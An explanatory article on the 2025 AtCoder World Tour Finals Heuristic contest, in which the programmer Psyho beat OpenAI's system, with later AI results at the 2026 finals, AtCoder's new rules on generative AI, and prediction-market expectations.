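# Psyho versus OpenAI at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals Heuristic contest

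## What was the contest, and what did competitors have to do?

The AtCoder World Tour Finals is a yearly invitational programming competition in Tokyo. AtCoder, the Japanese company that organises it, runs online programming contests and ranks the entrants. On 16 July 2025, the finalists in the Heuristic division spent ten hours on a single optimization problem, alongside an AI system from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, finished first. OpenAI's system, listed in the standings as OpenAIAHC, finished second.

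The event has two divisions, Algorithm and Heuristic. In an Algorithm contest, each problem has exactly correct answers, and a program either passes or fails. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*, competitors in that year's Algorithm final had 300 minutes for five tasks, with fixed values from 800 points for the easiest to 2,000 for the hardest. AtCoder reserves the Heuristic format for problems whose best solution is hard to find, and competitors try to write a program that does better than everyone else's.

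### Better answers but no perfect one

Sakana AI, a Japanese company that has worked with AtCoder, gives an example from a 2021 contest in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Competitors had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route that served them. It is easy to find a valid route and to tell which of two routes is shorter, but there are roughly 10^200 combinations, so no computer can check them all. Many of these tasks are also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that finds the best answer and stays fast as the problem grows. The number of combinations alone doesn't make a problem hard, since computers can sort a long list almost instantly even though it has a huge number of possible orders. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), which AtCoder staff co-wrote, describes how competitors usually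 work. They write a program, test it, look at what it does badly, and keep improving the score until time runs out.

Simulated annealing is the standard tool for this. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with any valid solution, however poor.
2. Make a small random change, such as swapping two stops on the route.
3. If the result is better, keep it. If it is worse, keep it anyway with some probability.
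4. Repeat, many thousands of times if the program is fast enough, while lowering that probability. Return the best solution found.

The search accepts some worse solutions because one that accepts only improvements soon reaches a solution that no single small change can improve, and it stays there even if a much better one is a few bad steps away. IEEE's *Simulated annealing* describes the control as a "temperature", by analogy with a metal that cools slowly. The usual formula accepts a change that makes the solution worse by an amount Δ with probability e^(−Δ/temperature). ArtInt, an online AI textbook, calculates that a change that is worse by one unit is accepted about 37% of the time at temperature 1 and about once in 20,000 tries at temperature 0.1. As the temperature falls, the search accepts fewer worse solutions, until it accepts almost none.

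The competitive programmer Minaiev guesses in *Converging on Simulated Annealing* that almost every winner of an AtCoder Heuristic Contest used simulated annealing, though he adds that he has little experience of such contests. Competitors who know the method still have to decide what counts as a small change, and how to compute its effect quickly enough to try a great many of them.

### The rules on the day

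The contest ran from 09:00 to 19:00 Japan time, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). Competitors worked on one problem and could use any programming language that AtCoder supports. They could submit repeatedly without penalty but had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 in ten hours. Between submissions, they could test their programs privately on as many cases as time permitted, using AtCoder's test input generator and a visualizer that animates solutions.

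During the contest everyone could see a provisional ranking, which AtCoder computed on 50 test cases. The final ranking came instead from a system test on 2,000 new cases, which AtCoder ran after the contest on each competitor's last submission that compiled. A competitor whose hasty final edit broke a good program would have been ranked on the broken version. AtCoder published a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of new cases with the problem and promised to release the list afterwards, so that anyone could check that it had not changed. First prize was 500,000 yen, second 200,000 and third 100,000.

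Ten hours is an unusual length for AtCoder. Imajuku and colleagues describe short heuristic contests of about four hours, where fairly standard methods are sometimes enough, and long ones of one to two weeks, where success often depends on deeper, repeated investigation. The length probably matters when one of the entrants is an AI. Sakana AI, which had entered its own agent in AtCoder contests earlier in 2025, estimated that in four hours a person revises a program at most a dozen times and an AI about a hundred times. Its agent did worse in two-week contests and on problems that did not suit simulated annealing. This suggests that a ten-hour final should have suited the humans better than a four-hour one, but not as well as a two-week one.

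### Robots, walls and shared commands

The contest problem, AtCoder's "Group Commands and Wall Planning", describes a 30 by 30 grid with between 10 and 100 robots on it. Each robot has a random starting cell and a random target cell, and no two robots share a target. Some grids also start with one or two straight walls. The aim is to bring every robot to its target with as few commands as possible.

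Competitors did not solve these grids by hand. They wrote a program that reads a grid it has never met before and has two seconds to print a complete plan for it. The plan begins with two preparations, which the program cannot revise once the robots start to move:

- It may add walls between any neighbouring cells, as many as it likes and at no cost.
- It sorts the robots into groups. Every robot belongs to exactly one group, and a group can have a single member.

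After that, the plan is a list of commands. An individual command tells one robot to try to move one cell up, down, left or right. A group command does the same for every robot in a group. A robot stays put if a wall or another robot is in its way. Within a group, the robots farthest along in the direction of travel move first, so a line of robots can move forward together.

Every command counts as one operation, whether it moves one robot, forty robots or none. The absolute score for a case is the number of operations plus 100 for each cell of distance left between a robot and its target at the end, and lower is better. Distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them, ignoring walls. A robot that reaches its target and then moves away gets no credit for having reached it. Since each remaining cell adds 100 times as much to the score as an operation, leaving robots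 short of their targets is almost always a bad idea.

The obvious approach is to ignore groups and move each robot to its target separately. On a grid of this size, a random start and a random target are about 20 steps apart on average, so a case with 100 robots would take about 2,000 operations, or more if robots have to take detours. A good program improves on that figure only by moving several robots with one command.

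A much smaller case has two robots and no walls. Robot A starts in row 10, column 5, and has to reach column 11 of the same row, six steps to the right. Robot B starts in row 20, column 5, and has to reach column 9 of its row, four steps to the right. Here are four plans.

| Plan | Operations | Cells left to go | Absolute score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move A six times and B four times, individually | 10 | 0 | 10 |
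| Group A and B, four group commands, then two individual commands for A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Group A and B, six group commands, no added wall | 6 | 2 | 206 |
| The same six group commands, with a wall just to the right of B's target | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Sharing the first four steps saves four operations. In the third plan, B overshoots its target by two cells and incurs a ruinous penalty. In the fourth plan, B reaches its target after four commands, and a wall blocks its next two moves, so it is still there when A arrives.

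With only two robots, the wall saves nothing over the second plan, because A needs just two extra commands. If we add robot C in row 15, column 5, with a target two steps to its right, the best plan without walls takes eight operations: two shared steps, then four more for A and two more for B. With one wall beside B's target and another beside C's, six group commands move all three robots to their targets. A well-placed wall can save more commands when there are more robots in the group.

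A wall can also get in the way, because one that stops a robot in the right place will stop any other robot that needs to pass the same way, and a real case has at least ten robots heading in all directions. An empty grid has 1,740 places where a program could put a wall, which makes about 10^524 possible layouts, even before counting the choices of groups and commands. A program could apply simulated annealing here by adding or removing one wall, or moving one robot to another group, and then checking whether the plan got shorter. But each check requires working out where all the robots end up, and there isn't time for very many checks in two seconds.

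AtCoder then converted the absolute scores into relative ones. For each case, it divided the lowest absolute score any competitor achieved by the competitor's own score and multiplied the result by one billion. If 6 was the best score on the small case above, a program that needed 10 operations would get 600 million points and the program that overshot would get about 29 million. Every case therefore carried the same weight, whether it had ten robots or a hundred. A competitor's provisional total could also fall without any change to their program, because somebody else had found a shorter plan. A program with the best plan on all 2,000 cases of the system test would have scored two trillion. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that Psyho won with about 1.81 trillion.

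### Who took part

AtCoder invited to the final the twelve people who earned the most points in its heuristic contests during 2024. A win earned 100 points, second place 75, third 60, and so on down to one point for thirtieth. AtCoder paid for the finalists' flights and hotels. They had to compete in person, and if one could not travel, the next person in the ranking got the place.

Press reports disagree about how many humans competed, but twelve is the better-supported figure. The list of finalists that AtCoder (2025) published the day before the contest has twelve names, including Psyho's, and the newsletter Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) also has him beating eleven humans as well as the AI. The lower count of eleven comes from the German technology news site heise, which puts the AI ahead of "ten other human finalists"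 in a field of twelve, and from Euronews (2025), which gives Psyho eleven opponents including OpenAI's system. Reporters may have counted the AI as one of the twelve finalists when it was a thirteenth entrant, or a finalist may have failed to turn up on the morning of the contest.

Psyho was 42 and had competed in heuristic contests for more than twenty years, with a reputation as one of the best ever at them. He had also been one of OpenAI's first employees and had worked on its bot for the video game Dota 2.

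OpenAI both sponsored the competition and entered it. Its sponsor's message, which wished all participants luck, appeared on AtCoder's pages for both divisions. Its AI competed in the Heuristic division as part of what AtCoder billed as a "Humans vs AI" exhibition match. AtCoder kept two sets of standings, one with OpenAI and one without, so that the AI could not lower a human's official rank.

OpenAI both sponsored the contest and competed in it, which raises questions about favouritism. The scoring left little room for it, since a program calculated the scores using test cases that were not part of the provisional ranking. The choice of problem is harder to judge from outside, because some problems suit an AI better than others. AtCoder credits this one to its own problem-setter, wata_admin.

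The public heard about the match late. AtCoder's account on the programming site Codeforces mentioned it on 15 July, the day before the contest, in *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025). Psyho has said he learned of it a week before the contest. The finalists had qualified through contests against other people and had little time to prepare for an AI opponent.

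The announcement promised "a cutting-edge AI developed by OpenAI" without naming the model. A reader commented to ask whether it would be a model already on sale, such as o3-pro, or a stronger internal one. Understanding AI later described it as an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reported that it ran entirely on its own for the ten hours, under the same rules as the humans, and that OpenAI had not disclosed which model it was. According to heise, AtCoder gave all participants identical hardware. That can be true of the machines that ran the finished programs, but writing a program with a large AI model takes far more computing power than a contestant's computer has.

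## How did Psyho finish ahead of OpenAI's system?

OpenAI's system led for much of the contest, but Psyho overtook it near the end. Yoichi Iwata of AtCoder attributed the result to the design of the programs. He said the system beat the competitors whose approaches resembled its own, while Psyho "arrived at a completely different solution".

### An early lead and a late change

Press accounts agree that the system led early and that Psyho passed it late, but they differ on what happened in between. Understanding AI reports that the system led for most of the ten hours. According to The Decoder's first report, the system briefly lost the lead, caught up, and then lost the lead to Psyho at the last moment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) says the system lost the lead midway and does not mention a recovery. The first two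 accounts are compatible if the system lost the lead only briefly before catching up, which is probably what happened. None of the three articles gives times or names the competitor who took the lead midway.

AtCoder's public list of submissions gives only a rough idea of who was ahead at any moment. According to the problem statement, the list shows the sum of a program's absolute scores, while the ranking used relative scores, which can rank programs differently. Suppose program X needs 50 commands on a small grid and 210 on a large one, and program Y needs 60 and 195. Y has the better absolute total, with 255 commands to X's 260. But if 1 is the best possible score on a grid, X wins on relative scores, 1.93 to 1.83, because its advantage on the small grid is proportionally larger than Y's on the large one.

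A third competitor's submission could even move the lead from one competitor to another. In this example, A is ahead of B until C submits a program that is excellent on one grid and terrible on the other.

| Competitor | Commands on grid 1 | Commands on grid 2 | Relative score before C submits | Relative score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 120 | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| B | 125 | 100 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
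| C | 50 | 400 | none | 1.25 |

C's short plan for grid 1 halves the points A and B earn there, and A loses more because A had the higher score on that grid. A single grid has much less effect when there are 50, but it can matter when two competitors are close. A change of leader during the contest therefore doesn't prove that the new leader had just improved their program.

Edwards (2025), in *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship*, reports that Psyho had been competing in several contests over three days. In a post after the final, quoted by Polskie Radio (2025), Psyho estimated that he had slept ten hours in those three days. He also warned that the results were provisional, though he thought his lead "should be big enough".

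### The final scores

ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* (2025) reproduces a 17 July post in which Psyho wrote that the results were official and that his lead had grown from 5.5% to 9.5%. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the same final scores as Edwards. Dividing each score by the 2,000 test cases shows how close that program came, on average, to the best plan any competitor found.

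| | Final score | Average share of the best score per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psyho | 1,812,272,558,909 | 90.6% |
| OpenAI's system | 1,654,675,725,406 | 82.7% |
| Difference | 157,596,833,503 | 7.9 percentage points |

Psyho's score was 9.5% higher than that of OpenAI's system. The same gap is 8.7% of Psyho's score, so the system finished 8.7% behind, not 9.5%.

For example, if the best plan for a grid has 100 commands, a program with Psyho's average would need about 110, and one with the system's average would need about 121. The actual gap must have varied from grid to grid.

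Neither program changed between the two rankings, so the larger lead must come from the new test cases or from how the programs ran on them. The increase may well be due to chance. A 5.5% lead corresponds to roughly 4.5 percentage points per case, compared with 7.9 in the system test. If the gap between the two programs typically varied by 15 points from one grid to the next, an average over 50 grids would often be off by two points or more, while an average over 2,000 would be off by only about a third of a point.

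Another possibility is that the OpenAI system's program sometimes ran out of time. AtCoder warned competitors that programs run several percent slower in the system test because so many run at once. A program that exceeds two seconds gets zero for that case. To explain the whole increase, OpenAI's program would have had to fail on about 73 more of the 2,000 cases than one would expect from the provisional ranking. Edwards and heise don't mention any such failures.

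Psyho clearly had the better program for this problem, because a gap of 7.9 points over 2,000 cases is far too large to come from chance differences between the grids. Edwards and Understanding AI both call the victory narrow, which is fair for the timing, since Psyho was behind until late in the contest, but less so for the final margin.

### Two different approaches

Iwata's remark identifies a difference in approach but doesn't describe either algorithm. AtCoder often publishes an editorial explaining how to solve a problem, but its editorial page for this one has only detailed standings. atcoder_official had promised live-stream viewers AI-generated explanations of the submitted code during the contest, with English translations.

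The task at least shows how much room programs had to differ. Moving 100 robots separately takes about 2,000 commands. No plan that brings every robot home can be shorter than the longest trip any robot has to make, because one command moves a robot by at most one cell. With 100 random trips, the longest is usually more than 40 cells. Good plans lie somewhere between those two figures, and programs can search for them in very different ways.

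One way is to start with the robots' separate routes and merge them:

1. Find a route for each robot.
2. Put robots with similar trips in the same group.
3. Use group commands for the part of the trip they share.
4. Bring each robot to its target with individual commands.

This saves little when the trips are too different. A program could instead start with the commands and change the grid to suit them:

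1. Put many robots in a few large groups.
2. Choose a sequence of group commands for each.
3. Add walls that hold some robots back while others keep moving, so that the same commands take them to different targets.
4. Use individual commands for the robots that still end up in the wrong place.

The second approach could save many more commands, but a good plan is harder to find because moving one wall can change where dozens of robots end up. Both approaches are examples of what the rules allowed, and Iwata did not say that either competitor used them.

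Simulated annealing can improve a plan within either approach, but switching between approaches requires writing a different program. This is risky in a timed contest, because a new program will often score worse at first than one its author has spent hours improving. A competitor who keeps only the changes that immediately raise the score will never switch. Psyho and OpenAI's system both had to divide the ten hours between looking for better ideas and improving the program they already had.

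An AI system has an advantage in optimizing a program because it can make far more revisions. OpenAI's system did better than people who were trying to optimize similar programs, and Psyho beat it with a different idea. Iwata likewise contrasted optimization with creativity and gave the human the advantage in creativity.

Psyho's approach was the strongest overall, but other competitors' programs probably beat it on a good number of grids. His average score was 90.6%, and it would have been 100% if his program had found the shortest plan on every grid. If, for example, he had the best plan on half of the grids, he would have averaged about 81% on the others, where his plans would have been around 23% longer than the best one.

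AI systems may also be able to find unusual approaches. Edwards wrote after the match that this ability remained unique to humans "for now". In a later four-hour AtCoder contest, an agent from Sakana AI took first place with an algorithm that did better than the solution the problem-setters expected, which was to build an initial solution by simple rules and improve it with simulated annealing. The agent also used simulated annealing, but it added a new rule of thumb for judging solutions, which Sakana AI calls "virtual power", and tried a wider variety of changes in its search.

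### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI disclosed little about its system. Edwards describes it as a custom reasoning model similar to o3, which OpenAI had already released. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The system worked without human intervention, so no OpenAI engineer could suggest a better approach when Psyho began to catch up.

The description "similar to o3" does not fully explain the system's result. An OpenAI spokesperson told Edwards that models like o3 rank among the top 100 in coding and mathematics contests, but this system came second in a world final. The model may have been considerably stronger than o3, OpenAI may have given it much more computing power, or heuristic contests may suit such models better than other contests do. OpenAI did not disclose enough to tell these explanations apart.

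OpenAI did not disclose how many copies of the model worked on the problem, how they shared their results, or how much the attempt cost. It also did not say what its staff had prepared beforehand. They could have written instructions for heuristic contests, or software to test programs and choose between them, and still not have intervened during the contest.

OpenAI disclosed somewhat more about its system in 2026. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during that year's Algorithm final that the system was a model with a "small harness", software that let it spend more computing power on a problem. He compared the model to GPT-5.6 and said the system had no internet access. Sakana AI disclosed more after its own win, putting the computing cost of its agent at about $1,300. There is no such figure for OpenAI's 2025 system.

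### Equal conditions

Edwards writes that AtCoder ensured "a level playing field" by limiting all competitors, including OpenAI, to identical hardware. heise may have taken its version of the claim from Edwards's outlet, Ars Technica, which it cites for other details. The contest rules on AtCoder's main page for the final do not mention hardware. Whether the claim is true depends on which computers it refers to.

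AtCoder ran all the submitted programs itself, with the same limits of two seconds and 1,024 mebibytes of memory for each case. OpenAI therefore could not win by running its finished program on a faster computer.

Competitors also needed computers to test their programs between submissions, and they needed to test on many grids because a small improvement is hard to distinguish from luck on a few. A test on 2,000 grids at two seconds each takes 67 minutes on one processor core, about four minutes on 16 cores, and four seconds on 1,000. A competitor with a large cluster could try many more ideas and be more confident about which ones worked. If AtCoder's hardware limit also applied to testing, OpenAI had no advantage here, but OpenAI did not explain how its system tested programs.

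The claim almost certainly isn't true of the model itself, since OpenAI runs models like o3 on specialized chips in data centers. The system may have used an AtCoder machine to test and submit its programs, but the reasoning that produced them happened elsewhere.

Psyho wrote his program without an AI assistant. He used an ordinary code editor with basic autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a word or line as the programmer types. Because OpenAI's system worked without a programmer, the match did not test what a strong programmer could do with the help of a strong AI.

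Since Psyho won, any extra computing power OpenAI had makes his result more impressive. It matters more for interpreting the results of the other finalists, who lost to the system. Their defeat shows that OpenAI's system could beat most of the world's best heuristic programmers in ten hours with an unknown amount of computing power, but not whether it could have done so on a single workstation or at a price an ordinary user would pay.

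### The choice of problem

Psyho said that a different problem could have left the humans far behind. This is plausible because the contest had only one problem. AtCoder used 2,000 test cases, so the result hardly depended on which grids came up, and it is good evidence that Psyho wrote the better program for moving robots in groups. But it is only one data point on who is better at heuristic contests in general.

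This problem may have favoured a competitor with a good idea over one who could make many small improvements. In a delivery problem, a program that swaps two stops only has to recalculate a few distances, so it can try millions of swaps in two seconds. Here, one changed wall can affect every later move, so checking a plan with 200 commands for 100 robots could require simulating up to 20,000 robot moves. At 100 million moves per second, a program could check only about 10,000 plans in two seconds. A clever program can avoid some of that work, but it can't rely on trying everything. Sakana AI's weaker results on problems that did not suit simulated annealing also support this explanation.

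However, the problem can't have suited OpenAI's system very badly, because the system beat every human except Psyho. The human win depended on him having the right idea for that task and finishing his program in time.

AtCoder evidently came to think the choice of problem mattered. Understanding AI reports that the organizers chose a problem for the 2026 Heuristic final that was designed to help humans succeed, but OpenAI's system still won.

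## Was it the last human win?

Psyho's win is the last human win over an AI at the World Tour Finals so far. OpenAI's systems beat every human in both divisions in July 2026. In other programming contests, people kept beating strong AI systems until at least December 2025. Contest results are weak evidence about whether people will stay better than AI at programming in general.

### Reactions in July 2025

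Psyho announced his win on X with the words "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "Good job, Psyho". Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) quotes both, along with a post from the next day in which Psyho called the hype "kind of bizarre" and said he had never expected so many people to be interested in programming contests.

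OpenAI presented its second place as a success. According to The Decoder, the company said no AI had previously reached the top three in a major programming and mathematics competition.

Much of the press treated the result as good news for humans that might not last. heise called it a "narrow but symbolic victory for humans", and PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee* (2025) found in it "some hope of staying ahead of our AI overlords". Tom's Hardware said in its headline that Psyho "might be the last human winner", and its article compared him to John Henry, the railroad worker of American legend who won a race against a steam drill and died of the effort. Tom's Hardware meant the comparison as praise for human will and creativity, but it isn't encouraging, since the railroads went on to use steam drills.

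One Tom's Hardware reader thought the match was unfair to Psyho, who could not use the internet, while OpenAI's model had "effectively memorized" it and ran on hundreds of processors. The same reader doubted that the task was hard, because standard algorithms can easily plan a robot's route. That would be true of the single robot the article described, but not of the actual task, which had up to a hundred robots sharing commands. Another reader was surprised that the AI had come so close.

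When the Guardian asked Psyho whether he would be the last human winner, he said it was "probable". This could mean three things:

- No human will beat the AI at this final again.
- No human will beat a leading AI in any programming contest again.
- People will no longer be better than AI at programming in general.

His answer makes most sense as a prediction about the final, where he had just watched an AI beat everyone but him.

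### An AI wins a four-hour contest

Five months later, an AI won an AtCoder heuristic contest for the first time. Sakana AI reports that its system, ALE-Agent, took first place in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025. The contest lasted four hours and had 804 participants.

The problem involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Competitors had to write a program that decides which machines to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. This is difficult because the benefits of an investment come late. In a simplified version, an apple machine makes one apple per step, and a builder makes one new apple machine per step. After three steps, each has yielded three apples, but after ten steps, the apple machine has yielded 10 and the builder's machines have yielded 45.

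ALE-Agent first submitted a program two hours into the contest and immediately took first place in the provisional ranking. It then traded places with a Japanese competitor, yosupo, before retaking the lead for good after about two and a half hours. The agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote several programs in parallel, summarized what it had learned from testing them, and used the summaries to write the next ones. Model fees made up about $1,000 of the $1,300 cost.

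Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because he thought a high score would require insight from experiments. He said the result stunned him. He thought humans were still better at gaining such insight, but that the agent made up for this by trying a vast number of variations.

Yoichi Iwata of AtCoder explained why the method worked. A program that changes one investment at a time rarely switches from one overall plan to another, because the steps in between are worse than either. ALE-Agent's program could rebuild a large part of the plan in one move. Iwata said the agent had previously stuck to the kinds of solutions the problem-setters expected and done well by implementing them better than most people, but this time it went beyond them. After Psyho's win, Iwata had argued that creativity was the human advantage, and this result weakens that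 argument. But the program written by yosupo, the agent's closest rival, also made very large changes to the plan, so the result doesn't show that the agent was more creative than yosupo.

ALE-Agent won one contest, but its results across all its AtCoder heuristic contests corresponded to a rating of 2,592, which would have placed it 66th among active users.

### The 2026 Heuristic final

The next World Tour Finals took place in Tokyo in July 2026, with OpenAI again as the AI opponent. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) describes a two-day contest with one problem. Competitors could not submit between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. The system test and the five-minute wait between submissions stayed the same as in 2025.

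AtCoder doubled the first prize to 1,000,000 yen and added a 600,000 yen "Humanity Prevails Award", a name that echoes Psyho's post, for anyone who finished first and beat OpenAI's system. Anyone who did both would have earned 1.6 million yen, more than three times what Psyho won.

AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026) profiles twelve finalists. Asked for his aspirations, the Georgian competitor nikaj answered "Not letting AI win". yosupo, who had lost to ALE-Agent in December, said he had added ChatGPT Pro to the programmers he respects. The twelve included terry_u16, the second-best human in 2025, but not Psyho.

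OpenAI's system won, although the organizers had picked a problem meant to favour humans. Psyho said OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI, which adds that the margin is hard to quantify. Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. A time estimate is probably more informative here than a percentage, because a program that scores 10% less than another may need only a small fix or a completely different approach to catch up.

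Psyho was the only person who beat OpenAI's system in the 2025 final, so his absence in 2026 makes the two finals less directly comparable. But if humans were days behind, one more strong finalist would probably not have changed the result. Like the 2025 final, the 2026 final had only one problem, but it is stronger evidence because the AI won clearly on a task chosen to help its opponents.

According to Tom's Hardware, 2025 was the first year an AI competed in the final. Psyho's victory is therefore the only human win over an AI at the event, and his prediction has held so far.

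### Do longer contests favour humans?

In 2025, Psyho thought longer contests favoured humans. AtCoder's experience was consistent with this. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, published a month before Psyho's win, the company warned that using AI to generate and select many candidate programs could be "extremely powerful" in short contests. ALE-Agent also had its best results in short contests.

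Psyho's own program is a good example of what a person can do with limited time. 홍 (2026), in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, a profile in a South Korean newspaper, summarizes the explanation he published after the contest. He thought that a program which carefully planned the groups, the routes and the walls together would take more than ten hours to write. So he simplified the problem:

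1. Put the robots in one group.
2. Move the group along a fixed route.
3. Keep changing the walls so that more robots end up at or near their targets.
4. Move the remaining robots individually at the end.

He prefers simple methods because he can test them quickly and loses less time if the idea is bad. Someone with a week could try the more ambitious design as well. An AI that writes code in minutes needs the extra time less.

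The 2026 final was longer than the 2025 one, but this time the AI won clearly. This isn't a clean test of Psyho's view, because OpenAI's system was a year newer and the problem was different. The ten-hour overnight break, as long as the whole 2025 final, may also have helped the AI. If OpenAI's system could keep working while submissions were closed, it gained many hours that the humans needed for sleep.

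Psyho may still be right that humans do better against a given AI when they have more time. In that case, AI progress has increased the time they need to catch up from under ten hours in 2025 to several days in 2026. However, his estimate of a few more days was for matching the score OpenAI's system had already reached. In a longer contest the system would have kept improving too, so humans might not have won a week-long final.

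### The 2026 Algorithm final

OpenAI's system also entered the Algorithm division, whose seven-hour final took place the day after the Heuristic final ended. Understanding AI writes that the company's models had not been good enough to compete in that division in 2025.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems with point values totaling 8,300. OpenAI's system solved all five. According to The Decoder, the best human, listed as tour1st, scored 4,300 points, and no human solved problem C or E. Given the point values, tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

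| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

Psyho followed the contest on X and described problems D and E as unusually hard even for an AtCoder final, where problems usually need a lot of thought and little code. Two hours in, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at both, and no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho concluded that the AI used to either find an answer quickly or get nowhere, but that this was no longer true. If he is right, people can't count on outlasting an AI that fails at first.

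Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. He also said that six months before the final, OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems. At the award ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

### Human wins in other contests

Humans have beaten leading AI systems in programming contests since Psyho's win. The Decoder reports that five people finished ahead of OpenAI's system at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. According to figures collected by the programmer Willison, the best human team at that year's collegiate world finals solved 11 of the 12 problems, more than Google's system, which solved 10, but fewer than OpenAI's, which solved them all.

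Meta's Hacker Cup in December 2025 was also close. deepswirl (2025), in *Thanks to Tourist for defending Humans (probably for the last time!)*, reports that tourist won with 71 points, while the winner of the separate AI track scored 70. This is weaker evidence about leading AI systems. deepswirl believed that a single researcher with a small budget had built the AI entry, so a large company might have done better.

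The title of that post repeats a prediction people had made about Psyho five months earlier. Understanding AI made it again in July 2026, writing that the World Tour Finals were "probably the last time humans had a realistic shot" at beating top AI models in a programming competition. As a claim about all contests, the prediction was premature in July 2025, but it has looked much more plausible since December 2025.

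At the 2026 informatics olympiad, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). To Ginsburg's knowledge, no AI had previously outscored the top human on the olympiad's problems.

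### Contests and software work

A programming contest leaves out much of what programmers do at work. The organizers specify exactly what the program should achieve and provide a score for comparing versions. Contestants don't have to find out what a customer wants, fit the program into a large existing system or maintain it for years.

The 2026 results show that an AI can invent and write algorithms for a well-defined problem better than some of the best specialists in the world. This ability is useful outside contests because companies have similar problems in delivery planning and factory scheduling. The results alone don't show whether an AI can do the rest of a programmer's job, just as Psyho's win in 2025 didn't show that programmers' jobs were safe.

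Psyho expects the work to change. He told the Polish news agency PAP that even if AI writes all the code, people will still have to define what to build and what it should do, as 홍 reports. An AtCoder final can't test this prediction because AtCoder defines the task for every contestant.

Programmers' everyday work is better evidence. In *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), a survey about future contests, AtCoder worries that a complete ban on AI would keep out people who routinely use it to write software. Many programmers have evidently adopted these tools regardless of who wins AtCoder's contests.

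### AtCoder's new rules

AtCoder has responded by restricting the use of AI in its regular contests. In October 2025, it had already banned generative AI in all its main algorithm contests, except for translating the problem (*Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, 2025). In heuristic contests, competitors could still ask an AI for ideas and code, but they could not set up an automated process that kept improving a program based on its scores.

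On 18 August 2026, AtCoder announced a ban on generative AI in short heuristic contests too, starting with the contest on 29 August. Under AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), competitors may not use a chatbot to understand the problem, develop an algorithm, write or debug code, or analyse results. With a prompt that AtCoder specifies, they may still use AI to translate the problem statement or convert AtCoder's tools into another programming language. They may also use certain code-completion tools. Under these rules, competitors will work much as Psyho did in 2025, when he used only basic autocomplete.

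AtCoder gave two main reasons. AI services can now do most of the work from the problem statement alone, which leaves less room for a competitor's own thinking, and people who pay for expensive plans get better models and more attempts. The defeat in July probably didn't start the change. On 24 June, before the finals, AtCoder had announced in *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) that it intended to ban AI in short contests. It had found that some ordinary chatbots would repeatedly test and improve a program without special instructions, so the old ban on automated improvement had become hard to apply.

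For contests that last a week or more, AtCoder plans two divisions, one for humans only and one for people who use AI. It has not set a starting date. According to the survey, both divisions would share a problem and a table of results but have separate ratings. Even the AI division would exclude systems built specifically for these contests, such as ALE-Agent, because AtCoder wants people to solve the problems. In the longer term, the company may offer every competitor the same AI service with a fixed spending limit.

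Starting in August 2026, AtCoder also licenses code that users have submitted, including in past contests, to AI companies for training their models, unless the users opt out (AtCoder, 2026). It says it needs the income to keep its contests free.

AtCoder is considering either banning AI at the World Tour Finals and other in-person contests or limiting it much more strictly than in the online AI division. These rules would apply to the tools that human finalists use. People will have another chance to beat an AI at the final only if AtCoder holds another exhibition match.

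## What did forecasters and prediction markets expect?

Four days before the 2025 final, traders on a prediction market put the chance of an AI victory at 25%. OpenAI's executives were more optimistic about programming contests in general. In February and March 2025, they had talked about AI becoming the best in the world by the end of the year, which was roughly half a year too early.

### How to read and score a forecast

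A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 25 and pays 100 if an AI wins. Buying it breaks even on average if the AI has a 25% chance of winning. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, which pushes the price down. People therefore read the price as a 25% probability. This is less reliable when few people trade, because one trader can move the price a long way.

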